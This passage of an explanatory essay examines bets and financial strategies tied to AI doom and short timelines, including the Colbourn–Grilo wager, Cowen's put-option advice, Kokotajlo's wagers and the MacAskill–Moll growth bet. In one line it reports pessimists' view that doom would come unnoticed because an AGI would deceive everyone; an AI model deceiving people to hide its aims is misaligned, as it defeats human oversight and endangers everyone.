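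One commenter objected that people who accept losing bets to promote a cause make all bets harder to interpret. As a more extreme example, the commenter cited Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor who lost a 2023 bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He thought there was about an even chance that he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the deadline if the world survived.

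That last expectation weakens the bet as evidence. If Colbourn's investments more than double, he gains by having Grilo fund PauseAI while €10,000 of his own money stays invested, even if there was never any danger of doom. An investor who was equally confident in start-ups but had no fear of AI could have accepted the same terms.

### Reserves, trust and collateral

Critics of the bet, including Yudkowsky, argued that Colbourn gained little if he had to set aside €20,000 for repayment to obtain €10,000. He could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own and kept the rest free to spend, whereas the reserve would go unused if doom came. Colbourn answered that he planned to hold about half his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that the world would last more than five years. Under that plan, he gave up little by keeping the reserve, but someone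 who was nearly certain of doom would have no such reason to hold one.

The pessimist could instead spend everything and repay out of later earnings, but the optimist would then have to trust them more. Jones thought trust was the real barrier to these bets. He suggested that a pessimist might owe $2 after twelve years for each dollar received if they put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if they did not. The higher figure would compensate the optimist for a 50 percent chance of default.

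A commenter on *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post about Jones's idea, noted that believing the world will end next year is itself a reason for others not to lend to you. Counterparty risk is greatest with the most convinced pessimists, whose beliefs the bet is supposed to test. One of Grilo's readers argued that someone who was almost sure of doom ought to spend the repayment money on preventing it, and worry about their reputation only if everyone survived. Colbourn replied that he put doom at only about 60 percent, and that this willingness to sacrifice the commons for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo expected the risk of doom to look much the same in 2027 as in 2024, so he doubted that Colbourn would become desperate enough to default.

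Collateral would help if the optimist could enforce the claim. A pessimist who pledged a house could still live in it until the deadline. Colbourn considered pledging a property in Manchester but had heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. Other forum users warned that such a deal might break mortgage lending rules and that the optimist might be unable to force a sale. An escrow agent would need both sides' trust and would tie up the money. An automated cryptocurrency contract would require Colbourn to lock up far more than he owed, in case prices crashed. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake.

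A forum user, bruce, tried to make the promise easier to enforce by using a gift deed instead of a wager (bruce, 2025, *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*). bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn separately promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each gift is due only if more than a billion people are alive at the time, so Colbourn would owe nothing after a catastrophe that left a few million survivors, whereas he would still owe Caplan. He repays only one and a half times the original sum, but much of it is due early, so the implied rate is again about 21 percent a year. The deed may still fail in court, and bruce offered no guarantee.

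### The challenge to borrow or short the market

When Caplan announced his 2026 bet, he also challenged people who expect doom in general. He had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

The probability of doom matters when someone decides whether to borrow, although it cancels out when they choose between two debts. A person who sees a 60 percent chance of doom before a loan at 10 percent interest falls due in 3.67 years expects to repay only about 57 cents for each dollar borrowed. Caplan therefore has a point about modest borrowing, and some people have acted on it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects money to be worth much less to him after AGI, has put off repaying his family's student loans and bought a car on credit.

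Massive borrowing is different, because few lenders offer large unsecured loans that fall due many years later, and a borrower who spends the money and then survives may go bankrupt. One LessWrong commenter argued that even if the universe had a 95 percent chance of vanishing overnight, people should still plan for the other 5 percent, since that is when they would need their retirement savings. This is a good argument against risking ruin, but it doesn't show that pessimists should save as much as everyone else. Money saved, unlike money spent today, is useful to them only if they survive.

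Cowen has urged pessimists to bet against financial markets instead. In a Marginal Revolution post, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he suggested shorting some markets (betting that prices will fall) or buying assets that gain when prices swing wildly. Pessimists had told him that doom would come as a complete surprise because an AGI would deceive everyone. Cowen answered that this implied years of further evidence and argument would not persuade any more investors, which he took as a sign of a weak case.

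Cowen made the advice more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). The journalist Tom Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone, and had objected that shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen told people with such views to keep their shares but spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options, which pay off if the market falls far below its current level. He thought most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe in which the holder could cash in. If nothing happened, they could regard the cost as mistaken insurance. He suspected they did not buy the options because, deep down, they did not expect things to get that bad.

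Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, thought Cowen had misread what these people expect from markets. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reported that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become transformative and also see some chance of extinction. Investors can profit from the first belief but not from the second. In financial terms, he argued, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Cowen dismisses such evidence because people who are wrong about AI can still earn normal returns by holding shares. That objection is fair for someone who holds a broad index fund, but less so for someone who concentrated their savings in Nvidia because they expected rapid progress in AI.

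A LessWrong user who worries about several kinds of AI catastrophe answered Caplan and Cowen in 2026 with four reasons why pessimists might not change their finances. The first was timing. An investor who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030 might see a boom in those years, lose the money, and die in 2032 anyway. Waiting is also expensive. One fund that holds contracts on future market volatility, for example, lost about 90 percent of its value in roughly five years. The second reason was that profits may become worthless if the financial system collapses. The third was that different disasters require opposite investments. Share prices might crash in a war but soar if AI companies gradually took control from people.

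The writer thought that the fourth reason, damage to one's reputation, explained most of the behaviour. People who want to persuade officials and donors need to look sensible, which is harder if they have emptied their pensions to pay for a farewell tour. The writer also noted that people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. This is strong evidence against Cowen's inference, because nobody concludes that those patients secretly expect to recover.

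Despite these replies, Cowen's advice still applies to some people. A person who expects AI to cause a financial crash or a war some years before anything worse, and who can spare $5,000 a year, has a good reason to consider the options, though someone who expects a boom followed by sudden extinction does not.

### Why markets cannot price extinction

A prediction market cannot pay anyone who correctly bets on extinction. Suppose a site sells YES shares that pay a dollar if humanity is extinct by 2030. Even a trader who thinks extinction 80 percent likely gains nothing by holding one to the end, because nobody would be left to collect. A NO share pays a dollar if anyone is left to receive it, so traders will bid its price up until the remaining profit only just rewards them for waiting. The price of YES therefore stays near zero however likely traders think extinction is. A trader might still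 buy YES hoping to resell it to someone more frightened, but then the price depends on what traders think others will pay.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that the bond market offers a better measure. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to become much richer. Either belief, if widespread, should push up real interest rates. In their simplest model the real rate equals 1 percent plus the economy's growth rate, so a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the rate from 3 to 31 percent. Real rates in their historical data never exceeded 5 percent, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

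Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning fails for predictions of extinction. Traders usually move a price early because they expect to be paid when everyone else catches up. A trader who predicts extinction makes money only if most of the market comes to agree while there is still time to spend the profit. A trader who is wrong gets fired, and one who is right still dies without profiting if the market doesn't agree in time. This also answers Cowen's point about persuasion, because many people could accept the argument for doom without enough investors accepting it to move a market. Other forum users thought Yudkowsky had assumed too sudden an end. If AI first brought rapid growth, or wars and terrorism, interest rates could rise early enough for traders to profit.

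Some proposals avoid the problem by paying out before a catastrophe or in worlds that escape one. Bets on protective policies, such as a moratorium on data centres, pay out in worlds that escape. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. It also cites Hanson's idea of a market in tickets to a survival shelter, where ticket prices should rise as people become more afraid. But a shelter offers little protection against an AI that sets out to kill everyone, so prices would mostly reflect fear of disasters that leave survivors.

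## Daniel Kokotajlo's wagers and the bets on economic measures

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who now forecasts AI at the AI Futures Project, thought there was about a 50 percent chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, after which it would be too late to influence how AI turned out. Even if nobody died, money paid to him after that point would be worth roughly nothing to him, since he expected to have enough left for his own needs. He asked on LessWrong how he could still bet on his timeline.

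One reader suggested that Kokotajlo take $100 immediately and repay $1,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo had already made a similar bet, but pointed out that with a low-interest loan he would owe only about $130. Another reader considered Nvidia shares. Nvidia was then worth $360 billion, so its value would rise only about sixfold even if it became the largest company in the world. The reader doubted that the chance of this happening within a decade was above 15 percent. Kokotajlo replied that small sums would not help him much, but that he would like to hear of any way to multiply his savings by ten. In October 2025 Nvidia's value passed $5 trillion, about fourteen times what it was when the reader considered the shares. Buying them would have been a better bet on rapid AI progress than any of the wagers Kokotajlo made, and he would not have had to find someone to bet against him.

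What he wanted was knowledge and help. Posting as kokotajlod, in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he proposed three deals to people with longer timelines:

- He would pay someone now. If they later came round to his view, they would say publicly that he had been right and give him a platform.
- He would pay someone to discuss timelines with him for two hours, on the record, with the right to a second conversation later.
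- Someone would spend a fixed share of their working hours on projects of his choosing for five years. He would then spend the same share of his own hours on theirs for the rest of his life.

The exchange of work resembles a prepaid bet. Kokotajlo would get help when he thought it mattered most, and would do work in return in later years, when his work could no longer change much if he was right.

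Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, answered each proposal. He would accept the first deal, but hoped to give Kokotajlo credit without being paid. Kokotajlo had already noticed another flaw, that the person who owed the admission would also decide whether it was due. Shah valued his time at $1,000 an hour, so he would charge at most $4,000 for the two conversations. He doubted that either of them would change his mind, because he had seldom seen such discussions alter what people did. He refused to exchange work, guessing that he would achieve 10 to 100 times less on research he did not believe in. Kokotajlo accepted that criticism and said he might pay the $4,000. Neel Nanda, another reader sceptical of short timelines, offered to have the conversation for free.

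### What a refusal shows

Kokotajlo also made several prepaid bets, totalling about $1,000, which fall due in 2027 and 2030. He expects people to collect if AGI has not arrived by then. He later said the bets had not been rational and that he had made them only to prove he was serious.

Vasco Grilo, who had bet €10,000 against Greg Colbourn, tried to arrange a bet of the same size with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had forecast that humanity or its descendants would be using 1,000 times as much energy by 2031. Assuming steady growth from 2023, Grilo calculated that consumption should be about 32 times higher by 2027, and offered to bet against that. But Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and an economy of self-replicating robots within about three more years, rather than steady growth. His median forecast for energy use in 2027 was the same as Grilo's.

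Grilo then proposed an even bet on whether superintelligence, as Metaculus defined it, would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo objected that he would be staking money he valued before AGI to win money he would value much less afterwards. Grilo could pay in advance and collect double later, but Kokotajlo again thought a loan would be cheaper. Grilo calculated that he could wait 12 years for his money to double if he had a 90 percent chance of being repaid and could otherwise earn 5 percent a year, but only six years if his donations also became 5 percent less effective each year. He expected shares to do better than in the past, so he did not want to wait much beyond 2028. Doubling the money in four years amounts to about 19 percent a year, and Grilo agreed that Kokotajlo would be better off with a loan.

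In January 2025 Grilo offered Kokotajlo another even bet, with both payments adjusted for inflation. Kokotajlo leaned toward declining because Grilo was asking him to give up money to prove his sincerity, and he had already done that several times.

Grilo made a similar offer to anyone with short timelines. When nobody accepted, he concluded that people probably did not believe in short timelines. But his own arithmetic shows that someone could believe in them and still expect to lose the bet. He calculated that someone who was 60 percent confident of winning, and 80 percent confident of being paid after winning, would expect to gain 8 percent of the stake. With the same confidence of being paid, the break-even probability of winning is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56 percent. If the winnings are also worth only half as much after superintelligence arrives, the break-even probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.4),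 or 71 percent. Kokotajlo's median was around the middle of 2028, so he presumably put the chance of superintelligence by the end of that year only a little above 50 percent, which could fall short of break-even.

Grilo was willing to move the deadline later until the bet became worthwhile. This would help someone who expected to value the winnings at 40 percent of normal, but someone who expected to value them at only 10 percent would need to be 91 percent sure of winning. Grilo acknowledged that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, describes AI progress accelerating to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In a comment on it, Grilo called certainty of doom or utopia soon after AGI "a super extreme view". That view is extreme, but people can sensibly refuse the bet without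 being certain of either outcome.

His terms also carried risks for the other side. A commenter pointed out that a superintelligence might arrive in 2027 but go unrecognised until 2030, or that Metaculus might close first. Grilo offered to cancel the bet if the site changed its criteria, which addressed only part of the problem.

His answer to the point about loans was better. He argued that people should borrow from banks until further loans are no better than his bet, and then take the bet as well. This is correct for someone who has used up their cheap credit, but Kokotajlo had not. Kokotajlo admitted that he had put off researching loans because he found the task unpleasant. That makes his preference for a loan less convincing, but people neglect their finances for many reasons besides doubting their own forecasts.

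One commenter declined but suggested other terms. He would not take $10,000 in advance and repay $20,000 in January 2029, but he would start to consider it at about $15,000. Those terms imply interest of roughly 11 percent a year, which is close to the rate Colbourn could have paid on a loan and plausible for someone who believes in short timelines and has other ways to borrow.

### Betting without money, and betting on a scenario

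Kokotajlo avoided the problem of devalued winnings in a bet with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. They made the bet over dinner, and Kokotajlo recorded it under *AI Timelines*, a LessWrong discussion from November 2023. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine learning experiments but could not write the code. He thought that within four years AI assistants could probably do the engineering for most of them, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within fifteen years. If it happens within four, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's position; otherwise Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's.

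The loser has to change his mind, which costs him no money and is useful to the winner while there is still time to act on it. But the two men did not say how much the loser should change his view, and only Kokotajlo knows what his experiments require. The four years end in late 2027 at the earliest, and neither man appears to have declared the bet settled. Kokotajlo could argue for settling early. The AI Futures Project reported in August 2026 that Anthropic employees surveyed in April estimated that AI made them four times as productive at coding. Still, helping skilled engineers work faster is easier than doing their work for someone who cannot code.

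Erdil's views have moved anyway. In late November 2026 he and Kokotajlo appeared together on a podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) introduced by saying that the two agreed more than he had expected. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. He had previously thought that AI would probably not even replace the engineers on Kokotajlo's experiments by 2038 or 2039.

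The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against its 2025 scenario and described the first two bets in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that the new scenario would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit will pay $800 if the new scenario has proved at least as accurate by April 2028, and receive $100 if it has not. The judges will come from a list of three people, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the three best AIs available at the time.

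Kulveit needed an 89 percent chance of winning to break even. The writer of the announcement thought the team was "basically giving money away" to him, which implies that at least one person on the team's side put its chance of winning below 11 percent. By August 2026 the project estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had correctly predicted the automation of coding in early 2026 but was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects by the middle of the year. These results don't decide Kulveit's bet, because the judges have to compare the scenario with the earlier forecast.

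The team had many more offers, but noticed that most depended on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten $100 bets on that question amount to one $1,000 bet, and winning all ten would add only one success to a forecaster's record. The team asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if there was an explosion. These bets have another advantage. Whichever side lost would pay after an explosion, when money might have lost value, but if it loses value equally for both sides, the break-even odds stay the same.

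### Kokotajlo's timeline in late 2026

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. He once gave AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, but later cut the figure for 2024 to 5 percent. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

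In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, would exist before 2029. By 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast he co-wrote, put that milestone in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecast changed mainly because the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly due to AI. A model based on Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

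Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's estimate covers only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at research might still need data from other fields to match the experts in them, and METR had not studied that step. On the podcast, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave 10 to 20 percent.

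### The 2026 bet on explosive growth

The largest of these bets concerns economic growth. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X on 14 August 2026, and the parties agreed on the terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records three separate wagers, all at 4:1:

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
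| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and his two allies have therefore staked $60,000 against $240,000. They win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting as fast growth. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

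The bet settles as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure. Moll and Ho win if there is none by the bureau's first estimate of output for the last quarter of 2033. If a result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties will wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions will not reopen the bet. All payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the money to a charity that works on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. No money is in escrow, so payment depends on the losers' honour and concern for their reputations.

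The record gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20 percent, which is the break-even figure if money is equally valuable whoever wins. Suppose instead that a dollar in the fast-growth world is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar in the slow-growth world. Someone who stakes $1 on fast growth to win $4 breaks even when

*p* × 4*v* = (1 − *p*) × 1, so *p* = 1/(1 + 4*v*).

The break-even probability is 20 percent if *v* is 1, 33 percent if *v* is 0.5, and 50 percent if *v* is 0.25. The same formula applies to Moll and Ho, because the dollars they would pay would have lost value to them too. If *v* is 0.5 for Ho, he could think fast growth 30 percent likely and still expect to gain.

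Growth of 15 percent would not reduce *v* that much by itself. If a dollar's value to someone is inversely proportional to their income, as is commonly assumed, a 15 percent rise in income gives *v* = 0.87 and a break-even probability of 22 percent. A bettor would need to expect their income to double for *v* to fall to 0.5. The bet also pays out at the first qualifying figure, perhaps before most of the boom. But *v* may be lower for bettors who own shares that would soar, and greater than 1 for those who fear for their jobs and value the winnings more than usual. MacAskill's winnings will go to charity, so their value depends on how much good safety work could still do by then.

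The possibility of doom lowers the probability of fast growth at which the bet breaks even. Suppose someone sees a 12 percent chance of fast growth, a 48 percent chance of slow growth, and a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that makes all payments worthless. The bet breaks even for them because they think fast growth is a quarter as likely as slow growth. The chance of default raises the break-even probability. If *v* is 0.5 and the winner has an 80 percent chance of being paid, it rises from 33 to 38 percent.

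### What economic measures can miss

Moll can win even if AGI arrives. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect the economy to take a long time to respond, and they regard 4 to 5 percent as more reasonable. The threshold is also so high that MacAskill's side would lose even if US output per person grew by a steady 14 percent a year, a rate that would double it in a little over five years.

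*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year only in its extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Even that might fall just short of the bet's threshold if the population grew. The bet on fast growth could also be lost if the government slowed AI development. That would not show that short timelines were wrong, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

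In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a longer bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise he owes Caplan $1,000. If money keeps its value, Karnofsky needs about a 17 percent chance of winning to break even on average. Output would quadruple in twenty years at 7.2 percent annual growth, so he could win without growth ever coming near 15 percent in a year.

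His bet also covers catastrophes in which Moll's side would win, such as an economic collapse that people survive. Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count production that official statistics might omit, such as things AIs build in space for their own purposes. This makes the bet less likely to miss a real transformation, but Karnofsky has to trust his opponent to recognise one. If either of them dies before the bet is settled, no money changes hands, though Caplan has named substitutes to declare a winner.

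Grilo has also bet with the researcher David Manheim on unemployment, which can show harm to workers that growth figures miss. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but in the modest one AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point, and an ordinary recession could easily raise it more. The official measure can also miss job losses because people who give up looking for work aren't counted as unemployed.

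Growth and unemployment could both change too late to settle a bet. The AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to take only about a year, and expects most of the development to happen inside companies before AI spreads much further through society. If that led to human extinction, the last published statistics might look normal.

Simon Lermen proposed in 2026 that people who fear doom should bet on protective policies instead, such as a federal moratorium on data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. If such policies make survival more likely, money would be more useful to a bettor who won than to one who lost, so *v* in the formula above would be greater than 1. At 4:1 odds, someone who valued money twice as much after a moratorium would break even if the chance of one were 11 percent, and could profit by betting against people who cared only about the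 political odds.

One commenter doubted that a moratorium would make money more valuable, arguing that donations to AI safety might do the most good when decent policies had barely passed or narrowly failed, and much less when the danger was over or doom was unavoidable. Lermen replied that he had meant money for a person's own use, which is clearly worth more to someone who expects to live. Another commenter said that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives the bettor a reason to campaign for it, but gives whoever takes the other side an equal reason to block it, and ties up money that could have paid for campaigning. The bets would also distort the market's forecast, because people who feared doom would pay more for a moratorium contract than they thought its chances justified.
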